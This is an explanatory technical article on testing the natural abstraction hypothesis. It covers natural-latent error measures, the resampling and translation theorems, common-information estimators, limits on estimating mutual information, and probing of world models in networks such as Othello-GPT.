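This result is most useful when X′ has a large redundancy error. If that error is 32 bits, every latent misses at least one of the two conditions by 2 bits or more, so the search can stop.

The method needs the joint distribution, or at least a way to sample each variable given all the others. The designer of a small simulated world can calculate the distribution exactly. For photographs, the method would need a model that can fill in any missing patch realistically, and that model's mistakes would carry over into the latent.

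### A test with 24 noisy readings

Wentworth and Lorell checked the method on normal distributions, where matrix operations give every conditional distribution exactly. A hidden quantity Λ has a standard normal distribution, and the observations are 24 noisy readings of it:

Xᵢ = Λ + 0.5 ηᵢ

Each ηᵢ is independent standard normal noise. The program computes X′ from the distribution of the readings alone, without using Λ. The table compares the errors of X′ with those of the true Λ.

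| Error, in bits | True Λ | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Redundancy, using a single reading | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Redundancy, using all readings but one | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

The figure of 2.139 bits follows from the amount of noise. The precision of an estimate of Λ (one divided by its variance) starts at 1 and rises by 4 with each reading, so it is 5 after one reading and 97 after all 24. One reading therefore provides ½ log₂ 5 ≈ 1.16 bits about Λ. All 24 provide ½ log₂ 97 ≈ 3.30 bits, which is 2.14 bits more than one reading. Grouping the readings into three batches of eight would cut the error to about 0.78 bits.

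X′ does as well as the quantity that generated the data, which is a good result for the method. The theorem's guarantee is much looser. An error of 2.131 bits rules out only latents whose errors on both conditions are below about 0.13 bits, so the theorem still allows this system to have a latent with errors of half a bit. The test also used only 24 linear variables, compared with 50,000 in Wentworth's first simulation.

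A reader asked how to use resampling to find the natural latents in Llama, Meta's language model. Wentworth replied that he expects people will typically find some signal inside the network by whatever method is convenient, then check whether it satisfies the conditions. He had previously thought resampling would mainly be used to calculate latents from scratch. He now sees it mostly as a way to rule out better latents, for instance when someone trains a network in a toy world designed to have known natural latents. If the network did not learn the intended latent, the experimenter would want to be sure it had not found a better one.

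### Stochastic and deterministic latents

X′ is random even when the value of every Xᵢ is known, so Wentworth and Lorell call it a stochastic latent. For two variables, they measure the redundancy error of a stochastic latent Λ by I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), the information X₂ adds about Λ once X₁ is known, and by I(Λ; X₁ | X₂). A deterministic latent must meet the stricter condition from their 2025 translation theorem, that H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both small.

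A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave an example in which the temperature of a room affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, then temperature explains the connection between them, and you can learn nearly as much about the temperature from either sign as from both. But you can't determine the actual temperature from either, so temperature is only a stochastic natural latent between them. The deterministic natural latent is the coarser fact of whether the temperature is on the foggy side of the threshold.

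Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. The proof is easy when the error is zero. The joint probabilities form a table with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. An exact natural latent exists only if the nonzero entries fall into separate blocks, with X₁ and X₂ independent inside each block. The block's label is then a deterministic latent, and any stochastic latent is that label plus irrelevant noise.

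The problem is far harder with small errors. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own in August, using a result from a separate post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. That post replaces a latent Λ with Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone. Given X₂, Λ′ is independent of X₁, so half of the redundancy condition holds exactly. The post stated that the error on the other half would be at most nine times the original error, and a numerical search had found no counterexample.

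Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen worked through the proof for about 20 hours, hoping to improve the bound, and found that one step was wrong. The proof first dilutes the latent Λ, replacing it with a variable that equals Λ with some tiny probability and is otherwise constant. This shrinks every error by the same factor, which seemed to justify an approximation that holds when two distributions are nearly equal. But suppose an outcome has probability 0.2 under one distribution and 0.1 under the other. After both are diluted by a factor of a million, one probability is still double the other, and the approximation depends on that ratio.

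The result itself was also false. Harwood and Gillen found distributions where the error grew more than tenfold, and with Lorell's help they found others where it can grow without limit. In these cases, nearly all the probability is on a single outcome, and some of the others have probabilities around 10⁻⁹⁰. Wentworth and Lorell had dismissed similar cases in their own searches as numerical error. They now thought it more than 80% likely that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". The counterexamples did not affect the bounds for X′, because those have a different proof.

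Within days they had a weaker replacement. It bounds how much a distribution changes when it is forced to satisfy redundancy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Forcing one half of the condition and then the other produces a divergence no larger than the sum of the divergences from forcing each half separately.

Whether a deterministic latent must exist remained open, and the evidence that it must was numerical. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Harwood and Gillen computed the best stochastic and best deterministic latents for many pairs of variables. With two binary variables, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. With three values per variable, the highest reliable ratios were about 1.79. They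 also came close to a full proof for two binary variables whose values are equally likely.

Tables this small allow few interesting latents. In many of these cases, the best deterministic latent was hardly better than a trivial one. A constant latent fails only the mediation condition, with error I(X₁;X₂), and a copy of X₁ fails only the redundancy condition, with error H(X₁ | X₂). One commenter described a case where both do badly, with two strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but the constant and the copies are each off by k bits. The hypothesis is about cases like this one, where a concept does much better than knowing nothing or memorising everything, and the searches on 2×2 tables provide little evidence about them.

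In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell produced a new proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified. It shows that some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Others soon reduced the constant to 96 and extended the theorem to any number of variables, with a bound that depends on that number. They also found that the constant can't be lower than 1.948, so the searches on small tables had missed the worst cases.

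This result settles the matter in principle, but a factor of 96 makes the bound too loose to be much use in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.05 bits, the result guarantees only that a deterministic latent exists with an error below 4.8 bits, which is more information than many simple concepts contain. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the deterministic latent.

The 2025 post did suggest a simple way to search real datasets that does not depend on the faulty step. The method is to find three measured variables such that each one mediates between the other two. Any of the three is then a stochastic natural latent over the remaining pair. A dataset with 100 variables has 161,700 possible triples, few enough for a computer to check easily. But the method finds a latent only if someone has already measured it or something very close to it.

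### Two older measures of common information

Information theorists began studying the two conditions separately in the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner looked for the common part of two variables, and their definition matches redundancy. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, state it as

C_GK(X₁; X₂) = max H(Z), subject to Z = f(X₁) = g(X₂)

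where f and g are ordinary deterministic functions. Z is the largest variable that one can work out exactly from either X₁ or X₂. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) gives the version for any number of variables. Everything else that one can work out from each variable separately is a function of Z, and Z is unique up to relabelling.

Aaron Wyner's measure matches mediation. It is the size of the smallest variable W that explains all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂:

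C_W(X₁; X₂) = min I(X₁, X₂; W), subject to X₁ and X₂ being independent given W

Mutual information lies between the two measures, so C_GK ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ C_W. If an exact natural latent exists, all three are equal. Because I(X₁;X₂) = H(Z) + I(X₁;X₂ | Z), C_GK falls short of the mutual information by exactly the mediation error of Z.

For a finite table of probabilities, C_GK is easy to compute. If lines connect each value of X₁ to every value of X₂ that can occur with it, each group of connected values is one value of Z. These groups are the same blocks as before. However, the measure is very sensitive to noise. If two people have copies of the same coin flip, C_GK is one bit. If one of the copies has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, all four combinations become possible, the blocks merge, and C_GK drops to zero, although the mutual information has barely changed. Wentworth and Lorell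 noted that exact natural latents have the same problem. If every combination of values has nonzero probability, an exact natural latent exists only when the variables are independent, and then it is trivial. Real measurements are nearly always noisy, so any useful method has to tolerate some error.

C_W does not collapse in this way, but it is hard to compute. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can compute it in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Each value of W accounts for some of the probability in the table. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given that value, the cells it covers must form a complete rectangle with no zeros. The smallest W therefore depends on how large such rectangles can be, and finding the largest one is a known hard problem. Even approximating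 C_W to within 1/(8N²) bits is hard, where N is the number of nonzero cells. For a table with 1,000 nonzero cells, that is one eight-millionth of a bit, which is more precision than anyone testing the natural abstraction hypothesis needs. The result leaves open whether good rough approximations are easy to compute.

### Neural networks that separate shared from private information

Neither measure can be computed directly for images, because the table would need a row for every possible picture. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues instead train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a short code and reconstruct the input from it, with a penalty on the information in the code. Their version takes two views, x₁ and x₂. Each view has an encoder that produces a common code and a private code, and the network is trained to reconstruct both views.

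They relax the Gács–Körner condition by letting the common code be random, as long as its distribution is the same whichever view it comes from: p(z | x₁) = p(z | x₂). The training loss penalizes any difference between the two encoders' common codes. The network also draws the common code at random from one encoder or the other, so it can't rely on having both views. The loss penalizes information more heavily in the private codes than in the common one, which encourages the network to put anything the views share into the common code.

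The researchers tested this on pairs of scenes drawn from 480,000 possible computer-generated scenes, each showing one object in a room. The two scenes in a pair had the same object shape, size and viewing angle, but independent colours for the floor, wall and object. The common code contained 1.98 of the 2 bits that specify the shape, 2.73 of the 3 bits for size and 3.83 of the 3.91 bits for angle, and almost no information about the colours. The private codes contained nearly all the colour information and between 0.19 and 0.37 bits about each shared property. The researchers used the true properties to check the codes but not to train the network.

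The separation is impressive, but the method is much less reliable at measuring how much information is shared. The network estimated 15.0 bits, while the true amount was about 8.9. In practice the true amount is unknown and only the estimate is available, and Kleinman and colleagues point out that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Their theorem guarantees only that the common code as a whole will be separate from the private ones, not that shape, size and angle will be separate from each other, so success here is not evidence for discreteness.

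They also used pairs of handwritten digits of the same class, each rotated by a random amount. The common code seemed to represent the digit, while the private codes represented rotation and stroke thickness. This is close to what Lang, Jenner and Chan hoped to see in their proposed MNIST experiment, but it was easier to get because the researchers paired images of the same digit, which provides a hint that a single image does not.

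An experiment on eight-frame synthetic videos comes closer to measuring information at a distance. The two views were frames from different moments. The estimated common information generally fell as the delay between them grew but rose at the last frame, perhaps because many of the figures return close to their starting pose. If the hypothesis is right, the estimate should eventually level off at the amount of information about whatever stays constant through the video, but eight frames are too few to tell whether it does.

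For Wyner's measure, there is a similar network by Ryu, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Wyner VAE*. Their example is drawing a portrait of an adult from a photograph of the same person as a child. The artist needs a description Z of what the two pictures have in common, and anything else in the description may only be confusing. The network learns to generate both pictures, x and y, from Z together with separate random inputs for the details of each. Training minimises

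D(data, model) + λ I(x, y; Z)

where D measures how badly the generated pairs match real ones. Since the model generates x and y independently once Z is fixed, a good match means that Z mediates between them. Raising λ makes Z smaller and pushes details of texture and style into the separate inputs.

Ryu and colleagues applied the method to synthetic data and to pairs of real images, and found that a smaller Z gave better generated images. This suggests that compact mediators are useful, but it does not show that Z is redundant or that it is a concept a person would recognise. A stronger test would train both kinds of network on the same pairs. If the largest code that can be determined from either view alone were about the same size as the smallest code that mediates between them, the pair would have an approximate natural latent.

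### Blocks of a lattice

A method from physics is closer to Wentworth's original plan for testing abstractability, and it works on nonlinear systems. Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel introduced it in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (2018). They take a small block of a lattice, ignore a buffer zone around it, and train a network to compress the block into a few numbers H that maximise the mutual information I(H; E), where E is the environment beyond the buffer. The size of H is fixed in advance. The buffer stops the network from using H to encode details that matter only to the block's immediate neighbours.

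Their main test was the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. Physicists have long summarised a block of these magnets by its overall direction, and the network found this summary for itself. By repeating the procedure on the summaries, Koch-Janusz and Ringel also estimated a known constant that describes how the system behaves near its critical temperature. This is good evidence that looking for information about distant parts of a system picks out the quantities physicists use, at least in a system where they already knew the answer. The blocks were very small, though, some with only four magnets. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also chose the size of H themselves, so the test could not show how small a summary the system allows.

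## Measuring how well a candidate latent meets the conditions

Noisy data almost never contain an exact natural latent, so a test has to measure how far a candidate is from meeting each condition. Wentworth and Lorell measure this in bits, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence, written D(P‖Q), is the average number of extra bits needed to record samples from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

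### The two errors in bits

For mediation, P is the true joint distribution of the parts and the latent, and Q is a version in which the parts are independent given the latent:

mediation error = D( P(X₁, …, Xₙ, Λ) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁|Λ) … P(Xₙ|Λ) )

With two parts, this equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information the parts still share once Λ is known.

Redundancy has had three definitions, and figures based on different ones are not comparable.

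- The 2025 paper uses H(Λ|Xᵢ), the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one part. The error is the largest such value for any part.
- The posts on stochastic latents use I(Λ;X₂|X₁), which is what the second part adds about Λ for someone who has seen the first. As a divergence, it is D( P(X₁,X₂,Λ) ‖ P(X₁,X₂) P(Λ|X₁) ).
- The 2023 definition uses I(Λ;Xᵢ|X≠ᵢ), which is what one part adds for someone who has seen all the others.

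The first two differ by a single term:

H(Λ|X₁) = I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + H(Λ|X₁,X₂)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after seeing both parts. It counts as error under the 2025 definition but not under the stochastic one.

The 2023 definition is much more permissive than the strictest one, under which a single individual would have to reveal the latent, so only universal generalisations would pass. A reader asked how a statistical generalisation, such as women being nicer than men on average, could qualify, since meeting one woman and one man doesn't reveal it. Wentworth answered in the comments on his 2023 post with Lorell that the averages only have to stay about the same when one person is removed from a large sample.

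The size of the errors matters because of the translation theorem. If Alice's latent has redundancy error ε_red by the 2025 definition, and Bob's has mediation error ε_med, then

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a short algebraic proof that splits the uncertainty Bob's latent leaves about Alice's into two parts. The part that X₁ can't resolve is at most H(Λ_Alice|X₁). The part that X₁ can resolve is information X₁ has beyond Bob's latent. Since X₂ also nearly determines Alice's latent, X₂ must contain all but at most H(Λ_Alice|X₂) bits of this information. Bob's mediation error limits how much information X₁ and X₂ can share beyond his latent.

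Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Alice's latent is whether the first batch came up mostly heads. The second batch nearly always reveals this unless the bias is within about three percentage points of one half, and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. Therefore, if the two batches are exactly independent given Bob's latent, his latent must determine Alice's to within about 0.12 bits.

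*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses "approximately determined" to mean that the conditional entropy is near zero, and a footnote leaves open whether this implies that some function gives the right answer with high probability. For a discrete latent, it does. Someone who always guesses the most likely value is wrong at most a fraction 1 − 2^(−ε) of the time, where ε is the conditional entropy in bits, so an error of 0.058 bits allows at most 4% wrong guesses. The converse fails because a latent with an enormous number of values can be guessed correctly 99% of the time and still have many bits of conditional entropy.

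### Two noisy sensors

As an example of how to read the errors, a fair coin flip sets a hidden bit, and two sensors each read it once. Each sensor is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. The table gives the errors of three candidate latents, using the larger figure when an error differs between the two sensors.

| Candidate latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, stochastic | Redundancy error, 2025 paper |
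|---|---|---|---|
| The true bit | 0 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| The first sensor's reading | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| A constant | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

One reading leaves a 10% chance that the bit differs from the reading, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The sensors disagree 18% of the time, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. When they agree, only about 0.095 bits remain. The average after both readings is 0.26 bits, so the second reading removes 0.21 bits. Because the sensors disagree 18% of the time, one reading leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the two readings share 0.32 bits of information.

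The sensor's reading and the constant each meet one condition perfectly, so a low error on only one condition is weak evidence that a latent is good. Harwood and Gillen use trivial latents like these to set an upper limit on the error of the best deterministic latent. A candidate is interesting only if its error is clearly lower than that of both trivial latents.

The true bit barely beats the constant here. Its worst stochastic error is 0.21 bits, compared with 0.32 for the constant, but its total error across both sensors is 0.42, while the constant's is still 0.32. Under the 2025 definition, the constant has the lower worst error too, because a single noisy reading isn't enough to determine the bit.

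A comment on *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026), the post containing Lorell's machine-checked proof, uses the same kind of variables to show the trade-off between mediation and redundancy errors. The latent is a copy of the first variable with probability λ and is otherwise blank. For the two sensors, its mediation error is (1 − λ) × 0.32 and its redundancy error is λ × 0.68. Setting λ to 0.32 makes both errors 0.22, almost the same as the worst stochastic error of the true bit. An experimenter who saw only the 0.22 could not tell whether the candidate was the cause of the readings or an intermittent copy of one of them.

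More data makes the candidates easier to tell apart. Suppose each sensor takes 25 readings, and each set of 25 counts as one part. The majority in a set is then wrong about once in six million times. The true bit's redundancy error falls below a millionth of a bit under either definition, and its mediation error is still zero. The constant's mediation error rises to almost exactly 1 bit, and a copy of the first sensor's 25 readings has a redundancy error of 11.7 bits, nearly all of it noise. Wentworth and Lorell similarly argue that the general statistics of dogs can be a natural latent over large sets of dogs, since a random set of 1,000 reveals a lot about those statistics even though one dog reveals little.

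Continuous latents need more care. Two batches of 1,000 coin flips share about 3.9 bits, so that is the mediation error of a constant latent. The coin's exact bias mediates perfectly, but its stochastic redundancy error is about half a bit, because a second batch halves the variance of any estimate of the bias. With a million flips per batch, this error is still half a bit, while the constant's error has grown to about 8.9 bits, so the bias improves only relative to the constant. Under the 2025 definition, the experimenter would have to round the bias first, because no finite amount of data determines a real number exactly. A latent that records only whether most flips were heads has a small redundancy error, but it leaves unexplained about 2.9 of the 3.9 bits that the 1,000-flip batches share.

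Wentworth and Lorell also point out a problem with using the average frequencies in a die's rolls as the latent in place of its unknown bias. Someone who knows the exact frequencies and every roll except one can work out the missing roll. With the two batches of flips, using the total number of heads as the latent gives a mediation error of about 5.1 bits, which is worse than using a constant, because the total minus the heads in one batch gives the heads in the other. Sampling the bias from its distribution given the flips avoids this, because the randomness obscures the last few digits. A network that stores a running average very precisely could fail the test in the same way, even if the concept it represents is a good natural latent.

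An automated search also needs a constraint to keep it from choosing a constant latent. *Daniel C's Shortform* notes that the redundancy errors of the 2025 definition, summed over n parts, equal nH(Λ) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ). The search can therefore require the latent to have at least k bits of entropy and maximize the sum of its mutual information with each part. The choice of k then partly determines which latents the search can find.

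### Estimating the errors from samples

The probabilities in these examples are known, but with real data the experimenter has to estimate them from samples. This is easy for two sensors that each give a single reading, where 10,000 rounds give every figure in the table to within about a hundredth of a bit. Estimation quickly gets harder as the parts get larger.

The simplest method is the plug-in estimator, which counts how often each combination occurs and puts the frequencies into the formula. It overestimates mutual information, because chance coincidences in a finite sample look like dependence. If the latent has L values and the parts have K₁ and K₂, the mediation error of a perfect mediator comes out too high by roughly

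L (K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where N is the number of samples. For single readings, 1,500 samples reduce this bias to a thousandth of a bit. Two image patches of just ten black-or-white pixels each have 1,024 possible patterns apiece, and a latent with two values would need about 150 million samples to get the bias down to a hundredth of a bit.

This conflicts with grouping. Using 25 readings per sensor nearly eliminated the redundancy error, but it also gave each part 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible patterns. In this example, the experimenter can keep just the number of ones in each set, because only that number bears on the hidden bit. But in general, summarising the parts before the measurement can hide information they share and make a bad mediator look good.

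Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid counting exact matches. For each sample, they find the distance to its closest neighbours using both variables together, then count how many samples lie within that distance on each variable separately. If the variables are closely related, few other samples are that close on either one. The method assumes that probability is roughly even within each neighbourhood, which fails in high dimensions. If a million points are spread evenly over a 100-dimensional cube, a smaller cube must be 87% as wide as the whole to contain one point on average. The neighbourhood then spans most of the range in each dimension, so the estimator misses strong but fine-grained dependence.

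Neural estimators train a network to score pairs of observations, giving high scores to pairs that occurred together and low scores to pairs that someone shuffled. One well-known method, MINE, maximises

E[f(x,y)] over real pairs − ln E[e^f(x,y)] over shuffled pairs

which can never exceed the true mutual information if both averages are exact. As McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, explain, the problem is the second average. A few extremely rare pairs with very high scores can dominate it, and a finite sample will probably contain none of them. They also found a mistake in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

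Their main result applies to any method that takes N samples and returns a figure that is below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, that figure will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Such a method can therefore certify no more than about 47 bits from a million samples, and would need around 10¹⁴ samples to certify 100 bits.

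The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. Someone who draws a million images without a repeat can't tell whether the supply is unlimited or contains 50 trillion images, since a supply that size would produce a repeat only about 1% of the time. An image drawn from a supply of 50 trillion has at most 46 bits of entropy, and two variables can't share more information than either contains.

The limit matters more for the baseline than for good latents, because two neighbouring patches of a photograph may share hundreds of bits, while a good latent's errors should be a small fraction of a bit.

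A supporter of a candidate latent would want to certify that the mediation error is small, but this is also hard. Suppose a fixed but arbitrary lookup table turns every possible left patch into a right patch. Until some patch repeats, the pairs look completely independent, although each patch determines the other. No method can rule this out for large patches without assumptions about the data. Lang, Jenner and Chan make a related point in *Natural Abstractions* with a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Its input and output have the maximum possible mutual information, but knowing the output doesn't help find the input. Tests of the hypothesis should probably ignore dependence that no mind could use, but the definitions of the two errors include it.

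McAllester and Stratos suggest a more practical approach, which is to write mutual information as a difference of two entropies and estimate each from the loss of a trained predictor. For mediation this gives

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = H(X₁|Λ) − H(X₁|X₂,Λ)

The experimenter trains one model to predict the first part from the latent, and another to predict it from the latent and the second part. The difference between their losses on new data estimates how much information the second part adds about the first beyond what the latent provides. This estimate can be too high or too low. If the second model fails to use information in the second part, the latent will look like a better mediator than it is. In McAllester and Stratos's synthetic tests, this approach did better than the neural lower bounds.

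The redundancy error of the 2025 paper is much easier to measure, because it needs only a model that predicts the latent from one part. The model's average loss on new data, in bits, is an upper bound on H(Λ|Xᵢ), apart from sampling error. A low loss is therefore good evidence of redundancy, but a high loss may only mean that the model is poor.

A realistic test on something like the MNIST digits would probably be limited less by the number of test images than by models that miss a dependence, which more images can't correct. If the difference between the two mediation losses typically varies by 5 bits from image to image, 10,000 images give the average difference to within about 0.05 bits, and a million give it to within about 0.005. Experimenters could check their models on data with known answers, which is the purpose of collections like *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information*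 (2025).

Nobody seems to have published both errors for a latent inside a trained network. The 24-reading test in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* used a hand-specified distribution. The closest work is probably *Elementary Condensation*, which scores a model's concepts by a related standard. It has to assign each concept a scope, the part of the data the concept is about. A feature inside a language model may depend on every token (a word or piece of a word) the model has processed, whether the feature is about one token or the whole text, so dependence can't determine its scope. The essay instead defines the scope as the tokens that have mutual information with the feature. In a toy case where three tokens share a topic, this gives the right scope and a perfect score.

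Even very small measured errors would not be enough to establish convergence. The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* identifies a weakness when their predictions only approximately match. Two networks trained on finite data never agree exactly, so researchers would still have to check directly that one network's latent can be translated into the other's.

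### The choice of variables

All of these measurements start from a division of the world into parts, and Lang, Jenner and Chan object that the answer can depend entirely on that division. In their example, two particles are always either both on the positive side of a line or both on the negative side. Their positions share information, but the same pair can be described by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles, two quantities that share no information.

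If the two positions follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, they share about 1.2 bits of information, so a constant latent has a mediation error of about 1.2 bits. The centre of mass and the separation are independent, however, so a constant is a perfect natural latent between them. Both descriptions contain the same information, and physicists use both.

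Wentworth argues that the world has a preferred division into parts. Physical influences and a mind's sensors are both local, so the parts should be small regions of space and time. He sees no reason to use a variable that mixes the states of regions far from each other. How one describes the inside of a single region makes no difference, because relabelling the values of one variable never changes its mutual information with another.

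His critics doubted that this was enough. Describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable, even though each of those variables depends on all the particles. They also argued that one can't allow every local change of variables and still exclude the non-local ones, because many small changes in overlapping regions can add up to one that involves the whole system.

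A commenter on the 2023 post by Wentworth and Lorell gave a more everyday example. Someone takes one doughnut from each of three boxes. All the boxes have the same ratio of big to small doughnuts, but only the first two have the same ratio of chocolate to vanilla. That extra connection prevents a single latent from working for all three doughnuts. Another reader suggested splitting each doughnut into its size and its flavour, which leaves a shared latent for the sizes. The same reader warned that almost any collection of things has something in common, so a search that may split variables however it likes could find a "concept" that covers car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms and philosophy papers.

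Locality is a good way to choose the parts of a simulated gas or a lattice, where the designer knows which elements are adjacent. It rules out the most contrived divisions but doesn't determine how large the regions should be. Wentworth accepts that locality leaves some freedom in the choice but expects it to settle most of the question. Yet in the sensor example, going from one reading per part to 25 reduced the true bit's error from 0.47 bits to less than a millionth of a bit, even though all the variables were local. Locality also gives little guidance for a concept like monogamy, whose evidence is spread over many people and years, or for a network's activations, which have no positions in physical space.

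### The choice of distance

The result also depends on how far apart the parts are. Lang, Jenner and Chan point out that a gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but is lost in noise in another galaxy. Distance in time has the same effect, and the speed will not matter to anything by the heat death of the universe. The theorems available when they wrote were about the limit of infinite distance, where hardly any everyday concept would survive. Wentworth agreed completely with this criticism and said he was already working on the finite case.

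The later definitions apply at finite distances because the experimenter can choose two parts a few feet or a few seconds apart and measure the errors there. But a latent is then natural only at that distance. Lang, Jenner and Chan ask whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction or a continuous range of them. If the range were continuous, every choice of distance would give a slightly different concept, and two minds working at different distances would have no particular reason to agree.

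Wentworth and Lorell describe one kind of system that does have separate levels. In a Markov chain, where each state depends only on the one before, some features may last almost unchanged for T steps while the rest are thoroughly scrambled. The lasting features are then a natural latent between the first state and the state T steps later. For example, suppose a system consists of one bit that flips with probability 0.1 at each step and another that flips with probability one in a million. After one step, the first and current states share about 1.5 bits of information. From about 20 steps to 1,000, they share between 0.99 and 1 bit, nearly all of it about the slow bit. After ten million steps, they share practically nothing.

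An experimenter could look for this pattern by measuring shared information at many distances. Within a long flat stretch, the exact choice of distance would hardly matter, and the latent found there would be a good candidate for a concept that many minds could share. A steady decline would count against discrete levels in that system, even if each distance had a latent with small errors.

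## Training networks in simulated worlds whose structure is known

Wentworth's planned test of convergence needs a simulated world whose hidden variables the designer has chosen. A network trains only on the data these variables generate, until it can predict what comes next or act successfully. The designer then looks for the variables in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes.

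The best-known example is the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict moves in the game. The network, which researchers call Othello-GPT, is a transformer, the design behind most language models. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that it has 25.3 million parameters and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played. The network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, yet it learned to predict moves that were almost always legal. The hidden variables are the contents of the 64 squares.

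### Reading a variable out and changing it

A probe is a small model used to look for a variable in a network by learning to predict it from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were right 88 to 98% of the time, compared with 76 to 79% for linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations.

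The other way is to intervene on the activations so that they encode a different value of the variable, then check whether the output changes as the rules of the world require. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc in the network's internal representation of the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board rather than the real one.

A successful probe is weaker evidence than a successful intervention, partly because the probe may be computing the feature itself. The moves played so far determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board even from a network that merely stored the list of moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the original nonlinear probes. Linear probes can compute much less, but they can still detect information that was already easy to read from the input. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic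 Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained networks on pairs of elements from a mathematical set. In some of these networks, each input number stood for one element, so a linear probe could easily tell whether both elements belonged to a given subset before the network had computed anything.

A network may also contain a variable without using it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that a probe may be able to read several different descriptions of a world's state from the same activations, but can't show which one the network relies on. An intervention deals with both problems, because it works only if the rest of the network responds to the change.

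A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a network that learned to predict the next image of a small car in a valley from the car's present state and a random push to the left or right. The activations for different car positions lay along a curve. Moving the activations along that curve made the car in the predicted image move smoothly up and down the hill. Moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the image or made the car jump somewhere else. An experimenter who had tried only straight lines might have concluded that the network had no usable variable for position. Goodfire gives no quantitative results, but the example clearly shows a network learning a physical variable from pixels and using it.

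### What Othello-GPT learned

The linear probes had done poorly because of the choice of variables. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were highly accurate by the fourth of the network's eight layers, and edits along linear directions changed the predicted moves as expected.

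Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between a disc's colour and its ownership, meaning whether it belongs to the player to move. A disc that belongs to that player is black on black's turns and white on white's turns, so finding its colour takes an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which no weighted sum can compute. Ownership is the more convenient variable for the network because it plays both sides, whereas people watching a game see colours.

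Later tests make the result look more modest. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a simple baseline that assumes no disc is ever turned over. A nonlinear probe for black, white and empty was right 89% of the time, but achieved only 45% of the possible improvement over the baseline. The baseline must therefore get about 80% of squares right, no worse than the original linear probes. The evidence for a real internal board is strongest with the mine-and-yours coding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a single-layer version of the network, so much of the board may be easy to compute. However, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and regard their results as more direct evidence that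 such models learn the board.

Vafa and colleagues tested how Othello networks generalise. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a small number of games with these labels. If the network generalises according to the board, it should give the same answer for two move orders that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for different boards. They repeated this with many random labellings and scored each property from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer of the same design with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

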